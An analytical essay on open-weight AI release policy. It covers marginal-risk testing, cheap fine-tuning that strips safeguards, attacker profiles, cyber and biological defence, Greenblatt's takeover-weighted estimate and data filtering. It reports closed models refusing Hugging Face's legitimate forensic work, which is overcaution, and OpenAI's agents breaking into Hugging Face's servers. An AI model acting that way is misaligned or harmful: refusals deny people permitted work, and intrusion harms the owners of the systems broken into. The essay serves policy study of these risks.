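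Tse and colleagues' rule for deciding how carefully to test a model has a similar weakness. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard testing for those that equal them, and lighter measures for those well below. Because closed models keep improving, a model that would need standard testing today could qualify for lighter measures in a year, even though it could help an attacker just as much. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with "red lines", fixed outcomes that they consider unacceptable whatever other models can do.

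A release adds to the total risk only if it gives attackers something that earlier releases did not, and many new open models are worse than the best one already available. Defences may also improve between releases. If each release raises the risk by 10 per cent and better defences then cut it by 10 per cent, each cycle multiplies it by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and after ten releases the total is about 10 per cent lower than at the start. We can't tell from evidence about a single model whether the total is rising or falling. Someone has to track it, and no individual developer has much reason to do so.

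### Judging a release that nobody can reverse

A developer can test a model only with the tools and methods available at the time, but people will use the published weights with tools developed later. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software to connect gpt-oss to a browser and a command line. They note that other researchers have got better results by having a model divide its work among several copies. gpt-oss failed on the simulated networks with the tools of 2025, but many of its failures at hacking came from poor organisation, so better software might correct some of them without any change to the weights.

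People can also add knowledge that the developer left out. OpenAI had reduced some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data by about half, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain something by restoring what the filters removed. They found no sign that the reduction had made the model worse at biology, which suggests that the filtering had provided little protection and that restoring the material would not help an attacker much.

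When a developer leaves an ability out of a published model, others may soon add it. Less than a month after the release of Evo, a model for designing biological sequences, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a group of viruses that infect humans, according to a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security submission that NTIA quotes. The case is not evidence of misuse, because those viruses are not known to cause disease and doctors use them in gene therapy.

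For these reasons Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, whereas a closed model can be judged with its safeguards working. They would also treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. It is hard to say how much lower, because a test that ignores future tools starts to go out of date on the day of release, but a developer who allowed for every conceivable tool would never release anything.

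Old releases also matter less over time. An attacker in 2026 has little reason to use Llama 2, because better open models are free. An irreversible release matters most when the model is likely to remain the most useful one available for a long time, or when governments and developers later decide to stop publishing models. Attackers would still have the best open model released before that decision.

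The marginal-risk test compares the situation before a release with the situation after it, so it leaves out the value of being able to decide later. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that researchers will discover within six months that a model is far more dangerous than it appeared in tests. A developer who has kept the weights private can then decide never to publish them, a choice that is lost once they are published. If researchers find nothing, waiting will have meant losing six months of the benefits of openness, which could be considerable.

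### When an equal model is already public

If an equally capable model is already public, developers are right to answer calls for restraint by saying that withholding another protects nobody. A release can't be undone, so attackers keep access to the first model. That permanence is a reason for caution over the first release, but it also weakens the case against the second.

The condition requires the two models to be equally good at the task that concerns us after similar fine-tuning, and similar scores for general ability do not establish that. The existing model also has to be as easy for the attacker to run. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss without web access had an open rival at or near its level. It had no such rival on the troubleshooting test, and few rivals were as cheap to run.

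Two models with the same score may solve different problems. If each solves half of a set of problems and their failures are independent, together they will solve 75 per cent. An attacker could therefore benefit from having both, provided he could tell which answer was right. Models trained on similar data tend to fail at the same problems, so the real gain is probably much smaller, though not necessarily zero.

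Developers sometimes extend the reply to a model that they expect a competitor to publish soon. In that case, holding back still gives defenders perhaps a few more months. Two developers may also both publish because each expects the other to, although neither would have published alone. The reply justifies publishing only when another developer has already made the dangerous ability public.

### How seldom developers do the tests

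Most open releases lack the evidence needed for any of these comparisons. In the RAND review, only one of the 37 model families met all of Paskov and colleagues' criteria. A model that fails the criteria is not necessarily dangerous, and some developers may test more than they publish.

Tests for tampering are especially lacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* states that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no such tests, and that researchers have built few tools for running them. No one can test every possible alteration, yet an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to make one that works, even on a model designed to resist it. A developer who tries a few alterations and finds nothing alarming therefore has only limited evidence that other alterations would be harmless.

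This leaves little data for calculating the marginal risk of the next release. The comparison requires measuring both the new model and older ones after similar fine-tuning. OpenAI had to leave out the fine-tuned older models because it lacked the resources to fine-tune every rival. If each developer published results from the same tests on its own fine-tuned model, the next developer could use them as a baseline.

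### Which attacker to test for

The first of Kapoor and colleagues' six steps is to name the attacker, and many developers do this vaguely or not at all. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, examined the published safety policies of twelve frontier developers. Some were specific. Magic, an American company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. G42, from Abu Dhabi, mentioned an "individual with only introductory biology experience". Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe an attacker. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no such policies.

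Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, much as researchers in a clinical trial name their primary endpoint in advance. The description would cover six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. The choice of attacker affects the result because it affects how many attempts the test should allow. Counting a success if any of 100 attempts works suits an attacker with plenty of time and money, but a limit of five is more suitable for someone with little of either.

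Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from OpenAI's hacking tests to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. A person could make that many attempts unobserved when searching published software for flaws on his own computer, but probably not when trying to break into a live network, because hundreds of failures would alert its owners.

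In this scheme, "lone" refers only to an actor's organisational capacity and leaves the other five attributes open. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, had decades of training and a government laboratory. The invented attacker in Amazon's planning trial had taken one or more college courses and had $7,500. Both count as lone actors, but a model that was useless to one might greatly improve the other's chances. Policies that refer only to "individuals" do not distinguish between them. In the earlier work that Zhang reviews, a RAND report on the theft of model weights comes closest to a full profile of a lone actor. It describes one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

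OpenAI's imagined attacker, with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, was not much like either man. That choice makes sense if the aim is to find the worst case. The worst case also matters for lone actors, because they can download the altered models that skilled teams share. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and point out that an open release reaches all four groups at once. Elsewhere they say the danger from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can afford to run and fine-tune them. But only one group has to pay for the fine-tuning if it shares the result, and anyone can rent servers to run the model.

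Someone who downloads a model does not also get its maker's money, laboratory or patience. To measure what a release adds for lone attackers, a test could give the most dangerous altered version that a professional team can produce to people working alone with a few thousand dollars and a few months. A control group with the same limits would use the best open model already available, altered by the same team. No developer appears to have published such a trial.

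## What open models give to defenders and researchers

The case against publishing weights also depends on its fifth premise, that the added harm outweighs the benefits of openness. In July 2026, AI companies argued publicly over what those benefits are.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 set off the exchange. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter against such restrictions, which Microsoft posted as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that OpenAI,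 Google and Anthropic were missing from the first list of signatories. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. The version on Microsoft's website has more than 200 names.

The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to attacks. They also think openness makes AI itself safer, because outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards for it, whereas a closed model may fail in ways nobody outside the company can detect. Their claims about access are mostly economic. They say start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training their own, and customers can keep control of their data and change suppliers. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered copies are hard to trace.

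They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, widen access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation, which they consider legitimate, from unlawful copying of closed models.

Amodei replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States does, which could happen whether or not anyone publishes weights. He asks for a ban on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown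 on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, and so would need China's agreement.

The two sides disagree less than the publicity suggested. Neither wants a ban, and Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He rejects the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants to settle the question by testing. But a test before release can only measure what a model can do, and whether defenders gain more than attackers also depends on how quickly each side can act on the model's output.

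Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* points out that Anthropic also supplies the American government and defence customers, and argues that the company's warnings about China are not a safety argument. Since these commercial interests conflict, they are a poor guide to who is right about defence.

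### Defence in software

In computer security, attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker and help write a fix, which can then protect millions of users.

The best-known example of an open model helping a defender comes from Hugging Face, an American company that hosts published models and datasets. In July 2026 AI agents broke into its servers, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruders were two of its own models (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events, which Hugging Face first tried to analyse with closed models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an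 investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, which usually takes days. None of the log data, which included references to stolen passwords and keys, left the company.

*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a commentary on the incident, points out that closed models carried out the attack and then did not help the defenders, while an open one did. This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct legitimate work, but weaker evidence that the benefits of publishing weights outweigh the risks. Hugging Face's monitoring had already detected the intrusion, so the open model, GLM-5.2, mainly saved time. Hugging Face also had the servers and staff to run a large model at short notice, which most hospitals and small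 businesses lack. GLM-5.2 was useful because it did not refuse, which makes it just as useful to an attacker. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

A closed developer could instead give verified investigators a version with fewer restrictions. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit unknown flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). It later gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive work. This gives some defenders a head start without giving attackers the same model, but Anthropic has to choose whom to trust and will leave out many people with good reasons to want access, whereas nobody needs permission to use an open model. The Indian Express also reports complaints from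 security researchers that the safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 blocked defensive work.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and they can be slow to do so. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows in March 2017, but two months later a self-spreading program called WannaCry used it to lock computers around the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Attackers can study a fix to learn what was wrong, and AI makes this faster. For example, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users.

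Suppose a program runs on a million machines, and the owners of 900,000 install a fix within a week while the owners of the other 100,000 take 60 days. If attackers need 90 days to turn the published fix into an attack, every machine will already be fixed. If AI cuts their time to three days, the slower owners are exposed for 57 days, even if AI also helped the program's maker write the fix sooner.

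The claim that open models help defenders is strongest for software that updates itself and companies with capable security staff, and weakest for hospitals and industrial plants. Hospitals and plants often run old equipment that they cannot easily take out of service, and they are also where a cyberattack is most likely to kill someone.

### Defence in biology

Biological defences mostly consist of physical goods and the work of many people, so a better model speeds up only part of the job. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of a RAND analysis, reports that biology currently favours the attacker. It finds that defenders' only advantage is having more money, better laboratories and open access to science, and this advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

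| Defence | What it does | How soon it helps |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Suppliers check orders and customers before they ship DNA | Immediately where suppliers already screen; closing the gaps may take years |
| Detection | Doctors and laboratories notice an unusual outbreak | Days to weeks after people fall ill, if monitoring is in place |
| Vaccines | Vaccinated people are less likely to fall ill or die | Nearly a year for the first Covid-19 vaccines, and longer to reach most people |
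| Protective equipment | Masks and air filters reduce infection | Immediately if people already have it; otherwise months |

Screening is the only defence in the table that can stop an attack before anyone is infected, and it works whatever AI model the customer has used. However, Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* notes that screening produces many false alarms, which need expensive human review, and that new desktop machines let laboratories make DNA without ordering it. Companies in the industry's main screening consortium account for only about 80 per cent of the market, and some of the others may not screen at all. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it considers such design well beyond current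 AI.

DNA suppliers can improve their screening much as software companies fix flaws. Microsoft Research and others tested screening software against proteins designed by AI, which led to a stronger screening system. But each supplier has to adopt such improvements, and they offer no protection once a virus is spreading.

Vaccines show why a capable model may help the defender less than the attacker. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public, so a faster design would have saved almost no time. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in Western countries that December, after trials and a rush to build manufacturing capacity. At the end of 2021, about half of the world's population had still not had a full course.

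Amodei has this delay in mind when he describes biological defence as a multi-year task even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. AI may well shorten some of the later stages. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Shifts the Offense-Defense Balance in Biosecurity*, Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience discusses how AI could speed up vaccines and diagnostic tests while also making misuse easier. Still, defenders have to reach billions of people to counter an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

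Physical protection avoids some of this delay. A good mask filters out an airborne virus even if nobody has identified it yet. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) looks for measures of this kind that could protect civilians against the most difficult biological threats. But governments have to buy the equipment before they know whether they will need it.

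### RAND's layers and what publication removes

In August 2026 RAND (2026) proposed combining nine measures, because an attacker might get past any one of them. Steph Guerra, the lead author, grouped them into four layers in RAND's interview with her:

1. Manage access to dangerous information, through safeguards on models and vetted access to sensitive tools.
2. Keep attackers from getting materials, through gene synthesis screening.
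3. Detect misuse early, by monitoring how people use AI.
4. Respond quickly to an outbreak and trace who caused it, which may also deter attackers.

The strategy targets attacks at least ten times as deadly as the Covid-19 pandemic, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Guerra puts the pandemic's confirmed death toll at about seven million, so such an attack would kill 70 million people or more.

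RAND thinks that cutting off information and materials may stop an individual with little money or expertise, while a state is more likely to respond to the risk of being caught. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model weakens the first and third layers, because neither refusals nor monitoring is reliable once people run private copies. Openness therefore weakens the information control that RAND expects to work best on lone actors, and makes screening more important. RAND's nine measures include safeguards for open models, but Guerra says it is unclear whether anyone will ever make them tamper-resistant.

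RAND warns that some of the measures will take years to build, and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. There may be some time to build them. Guerra told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that AI had luckily not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

One possible standard for tolerating open release is that these defences should bring the risk back to its level without AI. Righetti's reviewers expected lone-actor epidemics to cause about 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 8,000 with it, so the defences would have to prevent 75 per cent of the 8,000. They would have to prevent 86 per cent on Righetti's own central estimate of 14,000 deaths a year, and 96 per cent in his scenario with new and more dangerous viruses, where expected deaths reach 50,000 a year.

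Combining defenses makes such figures easier to reach. If better screening stopped half of the attacks and a faster response halved the deaths from the rest, 8,000 expected deaths would fall to 2,000. Getting from 50,000 to 2,000 would take nearly five halvings. This calculation is valid only if the defenses fail independently. That is optimistic, because an unfamiliar pathogen could evade both a screening list and a diagnostic test designed for known diseases.

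Even with defences that meet this standard, open release would still lead to more deaths than closed release, because the defences would save lives in both cases. Suppose perfect safeguards on closed models would hold expected deaths at 2,000 a year, and open release would raise them to 8,000, a difference of 6,000. If new defences prevented three quarters of deaths in both cases, the totals would fall to 500 and 2,000, and open release would still lead to 1,500 more deaths a year. Someone who supports release on these numbers has to believe that its benefits justify those additional deaths.

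### Cost, competition, privacy and independence

Open models have real economic benefits, though the total is hard to estimate. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about a seventieth as much with DeepSeek V4-Pro as with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but a hospital summarising records or a school marking tests may not need the better one. Cheap open models also put downward pressure on the prices of closed ones, which helps customers who never download a model.

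Privacy matters most to people with sensitive data, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. A closed developer can make contractual promises about privacy, but a company that runs its own copy of a model does not have to rely on them.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the clearest evidence of why independence from a supplier matters. An order from the American government left Anthropic's customers around the world without the model for 19 days. A business running an open model would have kept working. Published weights can't be recalled, which makes publication dangerous but also protects users from being cut off by a supplier or a foreign government.

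It is harder to argue that open models make a country independent. The industry letter was about American leadership, but when Hugging Face, an American company, was attacked, it turned to a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Hugging Face did not need Z.ai's permission to run the model, but it will depend on Z.ai or another developer to publish a successor.

Most of these benefits don't require dangerous capabilities. A model with little knowledge of virology can still summarise hospital records cheaply and privately, which is why Amodei can call harmless open models a public good while worrying about the most capable ones. Benefits, like risks, should be measured by what a release adds to the models already available. Kimi K3 is already public, so the next open model contributes only what it does better or more cheaply. The industry letter describes the value of open weights as a whole. That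 is the right measure for judging a total ban, but it greatly overstates the value of a single release.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, put numbers on both sides of the decision to release model weights. He considered models that can significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, to make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them all closed behind good safeguards. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he estimated killed 30 million people. He thought that open release would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 per cent.

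A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, which is less than Greenblatt's total of 100,000. Reaching his total requires a yearly chance of about 0.33 per cent, or a pandemic that kills 100 million. Greenblatt expects the harm to be heavy-tailed because one attack might inspire others, and this could explain some of the gap. Using the confirmed Covid-19 toll of seven million would give only 7,000 expected deaths a year, but that count leaves out many people who died without a test, so the true toll is much higher.

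Greenblatt's total is about 17 times the 6,000 additional deaths that Righetti's reviewers expected from AI, partly because the reviewers considered only lone attackers and very small groups, while Greenblatt counted all bioterrorists. His total is also twice the 50,000 that Righetti gives for new and more dangerous viruses, though Righetti's 90 per cent range for expected deaths with AI extends to about 305,000 a year.

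Greenblatt then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the cost of 100,000 deaths a year at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To make up for that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent more than selling access to the same model would. He doubted that it could, and thought such a release would do more harm than good if only the ordinary benefits were counted.

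Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that it would probably do more good overall, because it could reduce a much larger danger. He thinks there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that AI systems will one day escape human control and take over, and he expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average, mostly through such a takeover. Open models may help prevent this because researchers outside the big companies can retrain them, study their internal workings and use versions that don't refuse requests. They also let the public see what AI can do, which could lead to better preparation.

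A rough calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If open models could help with every part of that risk, they would offset 100,000 deaths a year by lowering it by one part in 16,000 for each year of release. For someone who puts AI's expected toll at 0.1 per cent of humanity, or eight million deaths, the required reduction is one part in 80.

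Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, and open release could just as well raise the risk of an AI takeover as lower it. Greenblatt grants that open models may help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If that raised the risk by slightly more than the safety research lowered it, his conclusion would reverse. His argument is a persuasive reason not to count only deaths from biological attacks, but it is much less persuasive as evidence that open release saves lives.

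His advice is more cautious than the calculation. He would not campaign for such releases, because the deaths would be a grave harm and the gain is uncertain, and he thinks a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He also thinks people who worry mainly about a takeover should not campaign against release, but should press companies to keep their safety commitments, test their models properly, leave virology out of the training data for open models and support better DNA screening. He expects open release to become harmful once models can substantially speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or speed up research into new biological weapons.

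### Objections to the estimate

One reader objected that terrorists rarely try to maximise damage. The security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for plots that would do great harm at low cost, and entrants easily invented them, but real terrorists have seldom tried anything similar. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of would-be attackers greatly reduces the risk, but replied that his estimate needs only a few slightly competent attempts, and that publicity about an early attack could produce more. His reply reasonably defends a probability of around 0.1 per cent a year, but gives no particular reason to prefer that figure to one ten times lower.

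The other main objection is that releasing the largest models may do little for research. A reader who looked for safety research using the largest open models of the time, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, found very little. Researchers mostly used much smaller ones, with 8 to 32 billion weights. If so, developers could publish small models and keep the largest private without losing much research. Small models also take longer to reach a dangerous level of capability, and removing virology from their training affects fewer customers, because those who need it tend to use larger models anyway.

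Greenblatt answered that researchers do use models with 70 billion weights, some of which come close to the frontier, and that they will increasingly use larger ones. But he thought there was a substantial chance that further open releases would make almost no difference to safety research. He also acknowledged that the benefit would shrink considerably if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to their closed models. Researchers could then do much of the same work without the companies giving the weights to anyone else.

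## Release rules the argument would support

Several arrangements fall between a fully open release and no release, such as giving outside researchers access without publishing the weights. A less restrictive arrangement requires fewer of the argument's five premises to be true, but it also does less to stop a lone attacker.

### Publishing freely

Publishing weights freely makes sense if the argument fails at any step, for instance because models don't supply the skill that attackers lack, or an equally dangerous model is already public. This rule requires nothing of the developer before release and gives everyone the full benefits of openness. But nobody learns what the model can do for an attacker until attackers have it.

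Some large developers already seem to work this way. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss but did not present evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. Those models may have been just as safe to release, but outsiders had to take the developers' word for it. A lone attacker can choose the model from the least careful developer.

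### Publishing after testing

If AI might supply the skill a person lacks to cause mass harm, that is enough to justify requiring developers to test models before publishing the weights. Testing takes some weeks and some computing power, which will burden small developers more than large ones. The tests can prevent a release only if someone has decided beforehand which results would block it.

The American version is voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to design a framework by 1 August for developers to work with the government before releasing frontier models (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). The government would get access up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026), and the National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, 2026).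 The assessments may build on CAISI's existing voluntary agreements with developers, which focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model (Tech Jacks Solutions, *Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing Voluntary Federal Access to Frontier AI Models*).

The finished White House framework exempts open models made by American companies. Under it, the government asks to review only those closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

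This is nearly the opposite of what the problem of lone attackers requires. The government tests models that developers could still withdraw but skips those that nobody can recall. Hacking ability determines which models it tests, although most of the expected deaths in estimates like Righetti's come from biology. Thirty days is also too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which ran for eight weeks.

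The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The law requires developers of such models, open or closed, to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers over these duties in August 2026.

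The Act does not forbid open release as such. A fine may deter a company with European customers, but it doesn't remove copies of a model that are already released. The computing threshold would probably not cover small models, such as the Qwen model that Epoch AI scored level with Claude Opus 4.1. However, the Commission can designate a model on other grounds.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

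A developer can also publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. The case for doing this depends on the premise that AI supplies skill, and on the further assumption that the skill comes from facts stored in the weights.

In the best-known test of the idea, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the same design but different training text. To build a filter for the training text, they used another model to compile a list of technical terms from about 24,500 documents on biology relevant to weapons. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms.

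In the strict version, O'Brien and colleagues deleted every document the program flagged. That was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage, which used more specialised text. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to about 5 per cent. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. Both versions erred towards removing too much, so they also deleted some harmless documents.

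The effect of filtering was measured with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that kept them from comparing the possible answers. On the ordinary version they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but still better than chance, perhaps because a model can often guess which option looks right.

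O'Brien and colleagues tested general knowledge in 53 subjects, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension, and saw no loss of ability outside biology. These are standard tests, and the models were too small to be competitive, so a commercial developer might notice losses that the tests missed. A customer in virology or vaccine research would certainly notice a loss.

The gap also lasted longer than the effects of other safeguards. Most of these try to suppress knowledge a model has already acquired, and testers usually undo them within a few hundred steps of further training. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly wore away the suppression method that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, but it did not fill the gap in the filtered models. When the further training covered the missing subject itself, the gap withstood up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as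 many as the alternatives did.

Ten thousand steps would cost little to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard would cost under $100 for someone who already had suitable text. The text may be harder to obtain. The public research collection and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, about 27 times the budget of the imaginary lone attacker in Amazon's planning trial. They suggest that truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble.

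A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The filter had removed facts about one subject, but the models had still learned to read and reason by training on other text. Adding the suppression method made them worse at using the abstracts, though no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the researchers tried.

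How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. If he has already found the right paper, the model saves him some reading. If he doesn't understand the paper, an explanation may help him a lot. If he doesn't know which paper to look for, a model that lacks knowledge of the field may be no better at finding it than he is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, but nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models.

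### Biology and hacking

Filtering suits biology because the dangerous facts are precise and appear in a small share of all text. Most people who use a language model never ask about virology, so few would miss that knowledge.

Hacking is different because attackers and defenders need the same skills, which depend on ordinary programming. A filter strict enough to remove the ability to attack would probably make the model bad at programming, one of the main things people want from these models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats filtering for such intertwined abilities as an open question. A model can also learn about a computer system by trying commands and reading the results, which it cannot do with a biological virus. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, most failures at hacking came from poor execution rather than missing knowledge, so removing knowledge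 might not have weakened it much.

Filtering also doesn't reliably change how a model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to misuse. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on behavioral tendencies, which require little knowledge. If so, a model without knowledge of virology could still encourage someone to carry out a shooting.

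### Tamper resistance in late 2026

Two studies from October 2026 cast some doubt on the results for filtering. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, studied models trained on proteins instead of ordinary text. Biologists use such models as design tools, and developers usually publish the weights. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data and compared models of different sizes. As size increased, the filtered models improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but nearly as much on other proteins. The filter therefore mainly affected viral proteins, and it became more effective with size. But further training on the missing data restored the lost ability, and the computing for this cost about $80 even for the largest model, which had three billion weights.

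Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-examined two of the models from O'Brien and colleagues. They found that the filtered model's slower relearning could disappear or reverse for reasons unrelated to the information it contained. Their experiment had only three runs of fewer than 300 steps, so it doesn't establish what happens over 10,000 steps.

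Researchers have therefore made tampering slower but have not shown that they can make it expensive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* acknowledges that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering burdensome. That could still deter some lone attackers, because many people lack the skill to retrain a model and those who have it must still find the data. But if one skilled person retrains a model and shares it, others can use it without doing that work.

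Filtering is still worth doing where few users need the knowledge it removes, because it takes few resources and makes the model, as released, less helpful to a beginner. But partial filtering may achieve nothing, as OpenAI's use of it on gpt-oss suggests.

### Release in stages or to vetted users

A developer who is unsure about a model can offer it as a service first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. This works only if a closed service lets the developer notice misuse. It delays the release but gives the developer a chance to learn things that tests miss. Once the weights are published, a lone attacker has the same model he would have had if they had been released on the first day.

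Some arrangements stop short of that stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes splitting a model so that one part runs on the user's machine and the rest stays with the developer. The constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Another idea is to release the weights in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion.

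Özcan and colleagues suggest that some weights might in future go only to verified users for approved purposes, much as hospitals restrict access to medical databases. But a leak by any one recipient would make the weights public, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. If each institution given the weights independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking them (an invented figure), the risk of a leak would be about 10 per cent with ten institutions and 87 per cent with 200.

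Vetted access through a service avoids this, since the weights never leave the developer. Vetting is a better safeguard against misuse by beginners than by experts. It would keep out most beginners, but it would probably have let in Bruce Ivins, the specialist suspected of sending the anthrax letters.

### Waiting for defences

Developers could also hold a model back until the defences against its misuse are ready. The case for this depends on all five premises, but they need to hold only during the delay. Users would lose the benefits of openness only during that time.

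For software, the delay before release could be short. In the earlier example of a program on a million machines, the slowest owners took 60 days to install a fix. If defenders used a closed model to find the flaws and write the fixes in 30 days, a 90-day delay would give every owner time to install them. Real hospitals may take longer, and the model would go on finding new flaws, but a delay of months would at least let defenders remove the easiest targets.

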